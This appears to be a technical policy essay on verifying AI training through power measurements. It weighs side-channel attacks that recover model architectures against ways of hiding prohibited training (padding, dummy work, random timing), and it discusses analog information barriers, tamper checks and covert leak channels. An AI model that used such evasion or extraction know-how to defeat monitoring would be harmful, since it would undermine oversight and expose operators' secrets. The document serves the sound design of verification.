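Some non-training loads have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a repeating program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. Three classifiers each labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. Real inference could also be mislabelled if an operator processed large batches of text on many GPUs in step. An alarm therefore indicates a regular cycle, and the inspector would need other evidence that the cycle comes from training.

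Measuring a single GPU isn't enough to determine how well the method works. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the GPU's power draw by only about 0.4%, because it never had to wait for other GPUs. They plan to measure a training run on many GPUs with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

### What the cadence leaves unknown about a model

The cadence gives the time per training step. An inspector who also knew the number of accelerators and how efficiently they were working could estimate the number of operations in each step. As illustrative arithmetic, suppose a run uses 20,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They achieve 40% of that speed on average, and each step takes one second:

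20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per step

A common rule for transformers is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens per step, then

N × D = 8 × 10¹⁸ / 6 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸

Very different models fit this result:

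| Parameters | Tokens per step | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 13.3 million | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 400 billion | 3.3 million | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

Even the number of parameters would not determine the dimensions of the layers. A textbook transformer has about 12 × width² parameters per layer, so 80 layers with a width of 10,240 would contain about 101 billion parameters, as would 125 layers with a width of 8,192. For a model divided into experts, N counts only the parameters used for each token, so the full model could be much larger.

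In this example, the power trace supplies only the one-second step time. The inspector would have to get the number of accelerators, their maximum speed and their efficiency from elsewhere. If the operator also disclosed that each step used 4 million tokens, the inspector could estimate that the model had about 333 billion parameters. But if the efficiency could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate would range from 250 billion to 417 billion.

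Estimating the number of operations from measured energy still requires knowing the efficiency, because the energy used per operation varies. If the accelerators in the example used 12 megajoules for computation in each step, they could perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations at 1.5 picojoules each, but only half as many at 3 picojoules.

In their study of hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues point out that the shape of a power trace can't always distinguish two workloads. If one workload performs half as many operations as the other at every moment, but each operation uses twice as much energy, both draw exactly the same power, and even a faster or more precise meter would record identical traces.

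## Whether the attacks carry over to an inspector's trace

Facility meters are too slow to show a network's layers, so the risk to an operator's architecture comes mainly from faster measurements of individual accelerators. There are good reasons to expect the laboratory attacks to work on those faster measurements. An inspector would have permission to measure, could record for months and could practise on the same hardware. The operator's declaration would narrow down what is running, and a government could pay for the analysis. ModelSpy, the radio attack, did not need contact with the GPU.

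There are also good reasons to doubt that the attacks carry over. Frontier models run on many accelerators at once and in large batches, and their software merges some operations and splits others across chips. Attacks that choose from a list of candidate architectures can't identify a new design that isn't on the list. Researchers have mostly tested the attacks on small image networks running on one device.

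### What an inspector has that an attacker lacks

Long access lets an inspector reduce noise by averaging. A training run with one-second steps repeats the same work about 2.6 million times in 30 days. If the inspector could line up all those steps, averaging them would reduce the random noise to about 1/1,600 of its level in a single step. Real steps vary in length, so the gain would be smaller.

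Averaging over steps helps an attacker recover the architecture, which normally stays the same throughout a run, but not the weights, which training changes at every step. Weights stay fixed during inference, but to recover them then, an attacker would need to know the inputs and have a much faster probe. *BarraCUDA*'s probe had to sample about 25,000 times as fast as Kimpson's.

Profiling works better on the same hardware as the target. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one GPU model and tested it on another from the same generation, it labelled about 86% to 92% of time steps correctly. It did much worse across generations, and reached about 98% when the GPU model was the same for both. An inspector could buy the matching GPU. Some verification plans already assume this. Baker and colleagues, for example, propose recording the signatures of permitted work on the inspector's own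 hardware.

The operator's software is harder to obtain, and ModelSpy did badly on a software library it had not been trained on. But once an inspector has a good profile, it may stay useful for a while. Kimpson's check, built from recordings made on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation across four days, all at the very start of a run.

Better verification methods could also make attacks easier. One open research problem that Baker and colleagues list is predicting a workload's physical signature, such as its power draw, from a description of the workload and the cluster. An inspector with a tool for this could predict the signatures of many candidate designs and keep the one that best fits the trace. TPUXtract worked similarly, but it measured each candidate's signature instead of predicting it.

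How much a declaration helps an attacker depends on what it contains. Kimpson's declarations named only the kind of work, such as text generation, which does not reveal the architecture. A declaration of the batch size, the number of chips and the way the model is divided among them would help much more, because layer timings are hard to interpret without these details. Baker and colleagues would prefer operators to make declarations through technology that preserves confidentiality, in which case the inspector might never see these details.

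A larger budget would help an inspector mostly by paying for more training data, but it couldn't recover details that the meter never recorded. Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on 2,560 architectures, and a government could afford to record many more on data-center GPUs. Scher and Thiergart expect the states trying to evade verification to be well resourced, and an inspecting state could presumably spend as freely on analysis.

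An agreement could also limit the operator's defences. Xiao and colleagues suggest hiding a network by running dummy networks on the same GPU. Under a signature check, undeclared dummy work would set off the alarm, so the operator would have to declare it and include it in the reference recordings.

For an inspector, ModelSpy's sampling rate matters more than its range, because an inspector may be allowed to attach a probe. An antenna in a data center would also pick up many similar GPUs at once, and nobody has tested that case. ModelSpy needed only 10,000 readings a second after averaging. In Kimpson's recordings of an H200, 99.3% of the variance in a training trace was below 20 kilohertz. A probe built to detect training would therefore cover the frequencies that the architecture attacks used.

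Kimpson and colleagues see the known leakage of workload information as a reason for optimism about verification, but they note that it was observed in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. An operator who complies with an agreement may also make no effort to hide its workload, because it has no violation to conceal, but it still has a design to protect.

### What changes with a large model

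Operators divide large models among GPUs in two main ways, often at the same time. One, called pipeline parallelism, gives each group of GPUs a different set of consecutive layers. If an operator splits 100 layers evenly among ten groups, a probe on one GPU would pick up only ten layers. An inspector who knew the number of groups could multiply by it to get the total, provided the split was even.

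The other way, called tensor parallelism, is to split every layer across several GPUs. Each GPU still works through all the layers, so an observer could count them. The GPUs also have to exchange results within each layer, and the pauses might even make the layers easier to see. But the layers' dimensions become harder to work out, because each GPU does only part of a layer's arithmetic. If eight GPUs share a textbook transformer layer with a width of 16,384, each does as much arithmetic per token as a GPU running a whole layer with a width of about 5,800.

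Splitting a model across chips therefore seriously hinders copying it, but hinders counting its layers less. There is little evidence for either point, because none of the cable or radio attacks covered a split model and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs. Potluri and Koushanfar's review of attacks on neural network hardware classifies them partly by degree of parallelism, but parallelism within a single chip is a different problem from a model spread over many.

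The cable and radio attacks worked with large batches, so batching offers less protection than one might expect. Attackers have more trouble when batches vary as users' requests arrive and finish, because successive passes through the network then take different lengths of time. The GPU may also change speed. In tests by Horvath and colleagues, an RTX 4090's core clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz when the batch size rose from 32 to 128. A layer's duration therefore depends on the load as well as the layer's dimensions, but the number of layers stays the same.

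Software often merges consecutive operations, such as a convolution and its activation function, into one GPU routine. Xiao and colleagues handled this by adding merged operations to the list of layer types. They report little loss of accuracy, apart from some confusion over batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. The longer operation remains visible even when merging hides a shorter one inside it.

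The choice of software routine can also make a trace harder to interpret. In one 12-layer network, the GPU ran four of the convolutions with a different mathematical method from the others, and their signals differed too. Mohammadi and colleagues list compiler optimisations, mixed number formats and hardware scheduling among the causes of noisy, unpredictable traces. An attacker can learn many of these effects by profiling the same software, but frontier developers may write routines that nobody else has.

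### Designs that are on no list

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the field in "Spilling the Neural Tea", an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today. He writes that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as GPT or Llama, so recovering the architecture often comes down to detecting which design it is. If that design is public, detecting it shows what the operator is running without exposing a secret architecture.

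Only attacks that reconstruct a network layer by layer threaten an unpublished design. Xiao and colleagues point out that five layer types in a 100-layer network allow about 10⁷⁰ combinations, far too many to record. ModelSpy avoids this problem by learning the layers separately.

The search is much smaller for a transformer that repeats one layer. Suppose an inspector considers 30 widths, five feed-forward block sizes and ten attention-head counts. That gives 1,500 possible layers, fewer than the 5,528 that TPUXtract tried at each step. The inspector would have to repeat the measurements for different batch sizes, text lengths and ways of splitting the model, but a government might still be able to do this.

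The method would fail on a type of layer that the inspector had never profiled, and a newly invented layer might be what an operator most wants to protect. The inspector could still tell from the trace that something unusual was running, how long it took and how often it occurred.

### How far the evidence extends beyond image networks

Horváth and colleagues reviewed no attacks on transformers, but there is now some evidence, most of it from ModelSpy. In a preliminary test, Xiao and colleagues could see the attention and feed-forward steps of a four-layer transformer in its radio signal. They also reconstructed a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. Adversarial pictures designed with the reconstruction fooled the original 59% of the time, as often as pictures designed with the true architecture, compared with 24% for pictures designed with a mixture of other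 architectures.

Transformers may also be easier to read from a trace than older sequence networks in one respect. Xiao and colleagues explain that transformers and convolutional networks use large operations that run for longer, whereas the older sequence networks use many brief ones. So there is no obvious reason why a transformer architecture would protect a model from these attacks.

The evidence still has major gaps in scale and hardware, since ModelSpy's targets all fit on one consumer card. No published study appears to have reconstructed an unfamiliar network from the supply current of a data-center GPU. Rakin expects newer GPUs to leave new kinds of traces, but says attackers will need new methods to recover architectures from them.

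### How fast the layers go by

An illustrative calculation shows why the place of measurement matters so much. Suppose a model has 100 identical layers and a forward pass takes 0.33 seconds. Each layer takes

0.33 / 100 = 0.0033 seconds, or 3.3 milliseconds

so the pattern repeats about 300 times a second, a rhythm of 300 hertz. If the operator divides the same work into eight micro-batches and runs them one after another, each micro-batch passes through all 100 layers in an eighth of the time. Each layer then takes about 0.41 milliseconds, and the rhythm rises to about 2.4 kilohertz. The backward pass takes about twice as long, so its rhythm would be half as fast.

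A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second can only capture changes slower than 10 hertz, so it can't show either rhythm. Each reading would cover about 15 layers, or 120 with micro-batches.

A probe on one GPU that covers frequencies up to 20 kilohertz could show both rhythms. It would need at least 40,000 readings a second, or about 130 per layer (16 with micro-batches). Gargiulo and Kulp's probe detects changes from 34 hertz upwards, so both rhythms would be well within its range.

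Whether the rhythm appears depends on the GPU. If attention and feed-forward steps draw the same power and there is no pause between them, the trace will be flat no matter how fast the probe samples. If the operator splits the model across GPUs, the rhythm will also depend on how many layers each GPU runs and how much of each layer it handles.

Generating text is faster still. For a model with 14 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, every pass requires reading 28 gigabytes from memory. At 4 trillion bytes a second, this takes 7 milliseconds. With 40 layers, each would last about 0.18 milliseconds, so the layers would repeat at 5.7 kilohertz. A probe taking 40,000 readings a second would get only seven per layer, which might be enough to count the layers but not to see much inside them.

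### Why identical layers are easy to count but hard to measure

An observer can count identical layers by measuring how often the pattern repeats and dividing the length of the pass by that interval. In the first example, 330 milliseconds divided by 3.3 gives 100 layers. The observer doesn't have to identify each layer, so a few unclear ones wouldn't matter. The main risk is including time at the beginning or end of the pass that isn't spent on layers. An extra 10 milliseconds would make the count 103.

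The dimensions are harder to recover in a transformer with identical layers, because every layer gives the observer the same measurement. Maia and colleagues could correct their estimates for convolutional networks because the layers in those networks differ in size and have to fit together.

Using the textbook figure of 12 × width² parameters per layer, and two operations per parameter for each token, the time per layer is roughly

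t = 24 × w² × n / s

where w is the width, n is the number of tokens in the pass and s is the number of operations the GPU actually completes per second. (This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.) If s is 4 × 10¹⁴, these combinations all take 3.3 milliseconds:

| Width | Tokens in the pass | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,280 | 201 million |
| 8,192 | 820 | 805 million |
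| 16,384 | 205 | 3.2 billion |

Measuring more identical layers would make t more precise but would not separate w from n. An inspector who knew n from the declaration and s from profiling could calculate the width w.

The end of the pass might provide another way. A language model's output layer compares each token's final list of numbers with every entry in the vocabulary. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), which aims to recover a model's prompts and answers, targets this step because it is a large multiplication that dominates the final part of generating each token. For a vocabulary of V entries, the step needs V × w multiplications per token, while an ordinary layer needs 12 × w². Their ratio is V / 12w, so n and s cancel out.

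For example, if the vocabulary has 128,000 entries and the output layer takes 1.3 times as long as an ordinary layer, the width is about 8,200. This assumes that the GPU runs both equally efficiently, calculates the output for every token, and uses layers that follow the textbook design. No one appears to have published a test of this method, but it suggests that repeating the same layer design does not fully hide a transformer's dimensions.

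Mixture-of-experts models are less regular because the work in each layer can depend on which experts the tokens use. This would make the model's dimensions harder to infer. A trace detailed enough to show which experts were used might also expose data from the operator's customers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts.

Activation functions are probably the hardest part of a transformer's architecture to see. In a textbook feed-forward block with a model width of 8,192, the GPU performs 16,384 multiplications for every activation, two per unit of width. If the software merges the activation with the matrix multiplication before it, the trace may contain no separate event for the activation.

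### What could leak at each place of measurement

In the table below, "shown" means researchers recovered the information in an experiment, usually from a small network or a consumer device. "Untested" means a leak is plausible but nobody appears to have tested it. "Too slow" means the sampling rate is too low to read the information directly from a modern GPU.

| Place and readings per second | Layer count | Dimensions | Activation functions | Weights | Training schedule |
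|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip surface, up to billions | Shown on small chips; untested on data-center GPUs | Shown on small chips; untested on data-center GPUs | Shown on small chips; untested on data-center GPUs | Shown for one or two layers on small GPUs | Untested |
| Supply cable of one GPU, about 40,000 to 200,000 | Shown for image networks on desktop GPUs; untested for large language models | Shown for image networks on desktop GPUs; untested for large language models | Partly shown on desktop GPUs | Too slow for known attacks | Shown: training, inference and optimizer updates look different |
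| Antenna a metre away, 10,000 to 4 million | Shown on desktop GPUs, with errors in deep networks | Shown on desktop GPUs | Shown on desktop GPUs | One of three test weights ranked first | Untested; generated tokens are countable |
| GPU's own power readings, 1 to 100 | Shown only for models already recorded | Number of attention heads shown only for models already recorded | Too slow | Too slow | Shown: training differs from other work |
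| Rack meter, about 10 | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | Untested; summed chip readings show pauses for evaluation |
| Facility meter, 2 to 20 | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | Cadence observed in real runs; detection tested only in simulation |

Repeated runs might recover some of the detail that a GPU's own power counter averages away. This is much less likely to work with a facility meter, because the power supplies smooth out fast changes before the meter can record them.

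A trace that can't reveal individual weights might still reveal some of their general properties. Rakin says that no existing side channel can recover the weights of large language models in a scalable and predictable way, and he recommends that attackers look for coarser information, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one uses. GPUs can use faster routines for weights that are zero or use few bits, so these properties might show in a layer's timing or power. A supply probe could plausibly detect this, although nobody has tested it on an inspector's equipment.

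The training schedule is the most widely visible item in the table, and an inspector needs it to detect training. It can be commercially sensitive, but it reveals little about the architecture. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a program that copied the training cycle produced the same facility trace without training any model.

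## Measuring without revealing the architecture

An inspector who only wants to know whether a data center is training a model needs a yes-or-no answer. A detailed power trace contains much more information, so the simplest way to protect the model's architecture is to use a meter that can't record the extra detail.

### Limits built into the meter

A facility meter protects the architecture best but gives the inspector weaker evidence. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that even on a single GPU, an operator who matched the declared energy use could hide computation equal to at least 41% of an A100's capacity. A shared meter adds further errors.

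A meter that takes fewer readings can still reveal the pattern of a model's layers. Suppose the layers repeat 303 times a second and the meter takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. Since 303 is three more than 15 × 20, the pattern appears in the readings as a 3-hertz wave. Each reading falls at a slightly different point in the layer's cycle, so together the readings can trace the pattern's shape. The same aliasing affected Kimpson's recordings. Preventing it requires a filter that removes fast changes before sampling.

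A meter meant to protect the operator would need such a filter between the sensor and the part that converts the signal into numbers. The simplest type uses one resistor and one capacitor. The fraction of a fluctuation that remains is

1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²), with f_c = 1 / (2πRC)

where f is the frequency of the fluctuation, R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. A resistor of 32,000 ohms and a capacitor of one microfarad give an f_c of about 5 hertz. Applied to the earlier example of a 100-layer model, this filter would keep the training cadence and remove nearly all of the layer pattern, especially with two filters in a row:

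| Pattern | Frequency | Left after one filter | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cadence | 1 hertz | 98% | 96% |
| Layers in the backward pass | 150 hertz | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| Layers in the forward pass | 300 hertz | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Layers in the forward pass, with micro-batches | 2,400 hertz | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

An analog filter smooths the power signal before the meter records it, so the fast readings never exist. Both sides can test the filter's parts on a workbench, and changing the limit means physically replacing them. Software could do the same smoothing, but the meter would have to record the fast readings first. Anyone who controlled the software could then save those readings or switch the filter off without changing how the meter looks from the outside.

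The filter weakens the layer pattern without erasing it, so an inspector might recover some of it by averaging many training steps. Limiting how long the meter keeps its readings makes this harder. If each training step takes one second, averaging five minutes of readings reduces random noise only to about 1/17 of its original level, compared with 1/1,600 for 30 days. Five minutes of readings was enough for the simulated search for a training cadence at a facility meter. At 20 readings a second and two bytes each, five minutes takes up 12 kilobytes, so the meter could have a memory chip too small to hold much more. The limit works only if the inspector can't copy the readings before the meter overwrites them.

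A safe limit is harder to find for a probe on a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz, but a filter set at 200 hertz would let through most of the 150-hertz layer pattern in the table. A limit of about 10 hertz would be safer, but their probe can't measure changes slower than 34 hertz, so the inspector would need a different type of sensor. Rahman and Tajdari detected training with only one reading a second, but they also used the GPU's own readings of memory and data traffic. Nobody appears to have tested an external meter with a filter limit this low.

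### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Under treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, they mostly verified the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than warheads. One reason was that a measurement good enough to confirm that a warhead is real could also reveal how it was built. That information could help another country develop weapons or make the owner less confident in its deterrent.

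An information barrier addresses this by making the sensitive measurement inside a closed system and showing the inspector only the agreed result. Yan and Glaser reviewed the two main approaches in 2015. An attribute system checks whether the inspected object has an agreed property, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object with another that both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile.

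Attribute checks and template checks could both work with a power trace. An attribute check might test whether a data center's power has a strong, regular cycle between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. A template check would test whether a GPU's current matches a recording of its declared work, as in Kimpson's experiment. The attribute check needs no recordings of the operator's models, but it could flag a harmless program with a regular rhythm. The template check is more specific, but the inspector has to trust that the recording is authentic.

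### A barrier made from 500 simple parts

Most designs for information barriers use digital chips, which may have millions of components too small to see with X-rays, so it is extremely difficult to check that nobody has added a hidden function. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a barrier without digital chips, using about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of these parts carry the detector's raw signal.

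The method sends pulses of neutrons through an object towards a detector. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies, called resonances. Lower-energy neutrons arrive later, so a full record of arrival times would reveal a lot about the object's composition. The barrier instead counts neutrons only during an agreed time window and shows the total on a row of lights.

Kowitt and colleagues used two time windows, one at a time. The first ran from 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse and covered a resonance of uranium-235. The second ran from 95 to 105 microseconds and contained no resonance, which helps catch a fake made from a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies. Their result was the count rate in the first window divided by the rate in the second.

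In the test, a foil of highly enriched uranium represented a genuine warhead, and a plate of depleted uranium represented a fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the foil and 0.482 for the plate, a difference of about six times the measurement error. Repeat measurements of the enriched uranium agreed.

The researchers also placed a sheet of uranium in the beam. In a real inspection, the warhead's owner would keep the sheet's thickness secret and use the same sheet for both the template and the warhead being checked. The inspector could still compare the two ratios but could not work out the warhead's composition from them.

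The demonstration succeeded, but under fairly easy conditions. The neutron source was unstable, so the main result uses only the two steadier days. The targets had simple shapes, and the team did not test fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's warheads under an agreement. An AI agreement could therefore borrow ideas from this research, but not an established inspection practice.

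### Applying the steps to a power trace

Most steps have a plausible equivalent:

| Warhead experiment | Power trace |
|---|---|
| Measure a genuine warhead as a template | Record the declared work |
| Count neutrons in a window around a resonance | Measure the power's fluctuation in a band around the training cadence |
| Count neutrons in a window without a resonance | Measure the fluctuation in a neighbouring band |
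| Divide one count by the other | Divide one fluctuation by the other |
| Put a sheet of secret thickness in the beam | Put a filter of secret design, supplied by the operator, before the barrier |
| Show the counts on a row of lights | Light a lamp if the ratio passes an agreed threshold |

An analog circuit could make the measurements in the second column with filters and a comparator, a part that switches when one voltage exceeds another. Nobody appears to have built one for this purpose. The secret filter is the most doubtful step, because an operator could design it to block the signal that reveals the training cadence along with the signals that reveal the layers.

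Other difficulties come from the differences between a warhead and a GPU. A training cadence can drift, whereas a resonance stays at the same energy, so the circuit would need either a wide band or many narrow ones. The simulated method for following this drift compares many possible paths, which is easy in software but hard in a circuit with 500 parts. Kimpson's template check calculates 25 numbers for each window and passes them to a trained model, so it would also need a digital barrier. Kowitt and colleagues mention a proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose components are larger and better understood, but both sides would still have to check the software.

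A barrier also protects much less if the inspector can change its settings. In another test, Kowitt and colleagues moved a narrow window across a resonance of tungsten, a little further in each run, and the counts reproduced the resonance's shape. They suggest using this method to catch more sophisticated fakes. An inspector could do the same with a power trace, moving the frequency band after each answer to reconstruct the spectrum piece by piece. The agreement would therefore have to fix the bands, the threshold and the duration of each measurement in advance.

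Keeping the settings fixed protects the architecture more than limiting the number of answers does. One yes-or-no answer every five seconds adds up to 518,400 bits in 30 days, while describing a transformer that repeats one layer might take only 100 bits (ten numbers of ten bits each). An inspector who can choose new settings each time could therefore learn the architecture from a small fraction of the answers, whereas under fixed settings nearly all the answers repeat the same information.

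Hiding the measurements also makes it harder to notice when a template check has stopped working. Kimpson's badly configured monitor missed all the hidden training, yet during declared text generation it raised no more alarms than the good one. Running known training revealed the fault, because the good monitor flagged all of it and the bad one flagged only 0.17%. But this test can miss other faults, since the monitor whose threshold was set using recordings that contained a little training still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. An inspector behind a barrier would therefore need to test with disguised training as well.

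### Trusting the same box

The operator may fear that an information barrier contains a hidden recorder that saves the full trace, while the inspector may fear that someone has rigged it to show a pass whatever the GPU is doing. Letting the inspector open the device after a measurement would help them check for rigging, but it could also expose secret data still stored inside.

One solution is to check other copies of the same device. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies n copies, and the host (the operator, in a data center) takes apart all but two. The two sides then use the remaining copies interchangeably. They give the chance of an undetected malicious substitution as

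2 / (n(n − 1))

With ten copies, the formula gives a 2.2% chance that two particular copies both survive. If the inspector tampered with only one, however, that copy would survive with a probability of 2/n, or 20%. The two survivors' answers would differ if the tampering changed the answer, but a hidden recorder need not change it. The operator would need 100 copies to reduce the 20% risk to 2%.

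Baker and colleagues propose similar precautions for sensors in data centers. All parties would use the same simple, published design. The operator could oversee manufacturing, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The inspector could insist on a supply chain it trusts and on tamper-evident enclosures, some of which it could inspect at random. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, because even an untampered meter misses power that bypasses it.

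Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting the devices from the internet and physically restricting how much data they can send and what it contains. Restricting the content is especially important for architectures, because a limit of a few kilobytes would stop anyone from copying a large model's weights but would still let through a 100-bit description of its architecture. If the operator knows which tests the inspector is running, it can predict some of the output and check that nothing else is leaving.

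More complicated analysis would need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspector would supply and run the computers, and the operator would control the room. To make the room an information barrier, the operator could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise what appears on the screens and make sure that nobody carries out a storage device. Scher and Thiergart say that mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve, and Baker and colleagues say that such clusters have not yet been built.

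Scher and Thiergart also propose a way to avoid examining what the chips compute. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be fast enough for text going in and out, but not for the gradients that groups must exchange to train a large model together. The inspector would check the cables and networking equipment without needing a power trace or access to the code. This would suit a ban on large training runs, but not an agreement that allows training and limits its scale or purpose. It might also stop working if developers find ways to train with much less communication.

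### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Data can leak from a device through small variations in timing or signal strength, even if the messages look harmless. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to remove such leaks from the traffic between a data center and the outside world.

The gateway calculates hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the data passing through it and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has altered the data, the hash will no longer match.

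The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. It holds outgoing packets in a buffer and sends them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in the packet headers. Where a field has to be random, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

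The operator has its own protection against a dishonest inspector. The hashes travel through an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator also controls a device that re-times the hashes, and the inspector can use another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed them, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

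A power meter could send its results through a similar link. The operator could confirm that the meter sent only a pass or fail, at the agreed time, but could not change the result undetected. The gateway would not hide the power trace, and Cankaya and colleagues list power-line signals, radio emissions and heat among the channels it does not cover.

Some leaks would also remain in the network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a language model's output, because current methods for re-running a model don't reproduce its answers exactly. For 200,000 busy GPUs, this comes to 40 million bits a second. Faked hardware failures could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is negligible for somebody stealing weights, but a hidden channel of the same capacity in a meter could send a 100-bit description of an architecture in less than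 three hours. The team has not yet built and tested the gateway.

### What operators can do themselves

An operator can also make its hardware leak less by shielding it with metal enclosures or absorbing materials that block radio emissions. Mohammadi and colleagues say that shielding and filtering add little delay but are expensive and take up space. Shielding would help against an antenna in the next room but wouldn't affect an inspector's probe on the power cable. It therefore creates little conflict with verification, but it doesn't protect the operator from what the probe could reveal.

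Masking hides the values that a chip processes. For example, the chip might replace a secret value of 5 with two random numbers that add up to 5, such as 12 and −7, and choose a different pair each time. It performs the calculation on both parts and combines the results at the end, so its power draw no longer depends on the secret value in a simple way. But the layers still run in the same order and differ in size, so masking protects weights and inputs much better than architectures.

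Random delays are meant to hide how long a computation takes. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), Breier, Jap and colleagues tested them on activation functions running on a microcontroller. Without delays, ReLU took about 0.02 milliseconds on average and tanh took 0.52, so they were easy to tell apart. With delays, the averages rose to 6.31 and 6.81 milliseconds, and the individual times overlapped almost completely.

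But the two averages still differed by about 0.5 milliseconds. If the delays typically vary by 2 milliseconds, an observer who averages 400 timings can reduce the error to 0.1 milliseconds and probably distinguish the functions again. Breier and colleagues showed with a statistical test that the timings no longer revealed whether the input was fixed or random, but they did not test whether averaging could identify the function.

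The published costs come from small devices or special-purpose chips. Breier and colleagues report their own and cite two for masking:

| Protection | What it mainly hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a whole network | Weights and inputs | 3.5% more time, 5.9 times the chip area |
| Threshold implementation, a stricter form of masking | Weights and inputs | 64% more chip area, 5.5 times the energy |
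| Random delays | Activation functions | 2.8% to 11% more time for a neuron with 4,096 inputs |

The last figure depends heavily on the size of the layer. Without delays, a neuron with only 100 inputs would take about 2.3 milliseconds on the same microcontroller, so adding 6.3 milliseconds would nearly quadruple its running time. In a large training run, all the GPUs would have to wait for the one with the longest delay. Data center operators are also unlikely to accept a fivefold increase in energy use.

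### When protection hides the evidence

Power smoothing is a more realistic option for a data center, and operators may already need it to satisfy their electricity suppliers. Measurements of the extra energy or equipment it requires across a whole facility are hard to find, but the earlier example of a data center that draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds allows a rough estimate. Running dummy work during the dips to hold power at 100 megawatts would use about 10% more energy. A battery could instead level the power at 91 megawatts. It would need to store only 1.75 kilowatt-hours per cycle, but it would have to absorb 21 megawatts during each dip and deliver 9 megawatts the rest of the time.

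Either method would hide the cadence that an inspector looks for at the facility meter. In principle, an operator could protect the architecture and leave the inspector's signal intact by removing only the faster fluctuations, but utilities also restrict the slow swings. Southern Company's limits cover the whole range in which Kimpson and colleagues searched for a training cadence.

Grid operators can partly manage these swings without seeing inside a data center. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that data center operators share only their planned power use and the periods when they may pause training to save a copy of the model. Grid operators could then prepare for sudden drops in power use without knowing which models are running. However, the proposal depends on data center operators reporting their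 plans honestly, which an inspector can't assume.

If batteries do the smoothing, the inspector could put the meter between them and the chips. The facility could then draw steady power from the grid while the meter still recorded the cadence, and an analog filter in the meter could remove the faster layer patterns. This would take more meters than measuring the facility's supply at one point, and the inspector would have to check that no chips were connected elsewhere. Moving the meter would not help if the operator smoothed power with dummy work, because the chips would draw a steady load.

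Random timing causes a different conflict. Kimpson tested padding and varying the timing of training steps, among other methods, as ways to hide prohibited training. An operator might use the same two methods to protect a design during permitted training, and an inspector could not tell from the trace which purpose they served. As with dummy work, the operator would have to declare the protection in advance, and the inspector would need to check that the monitor could still detect prohibited training with the protection on.
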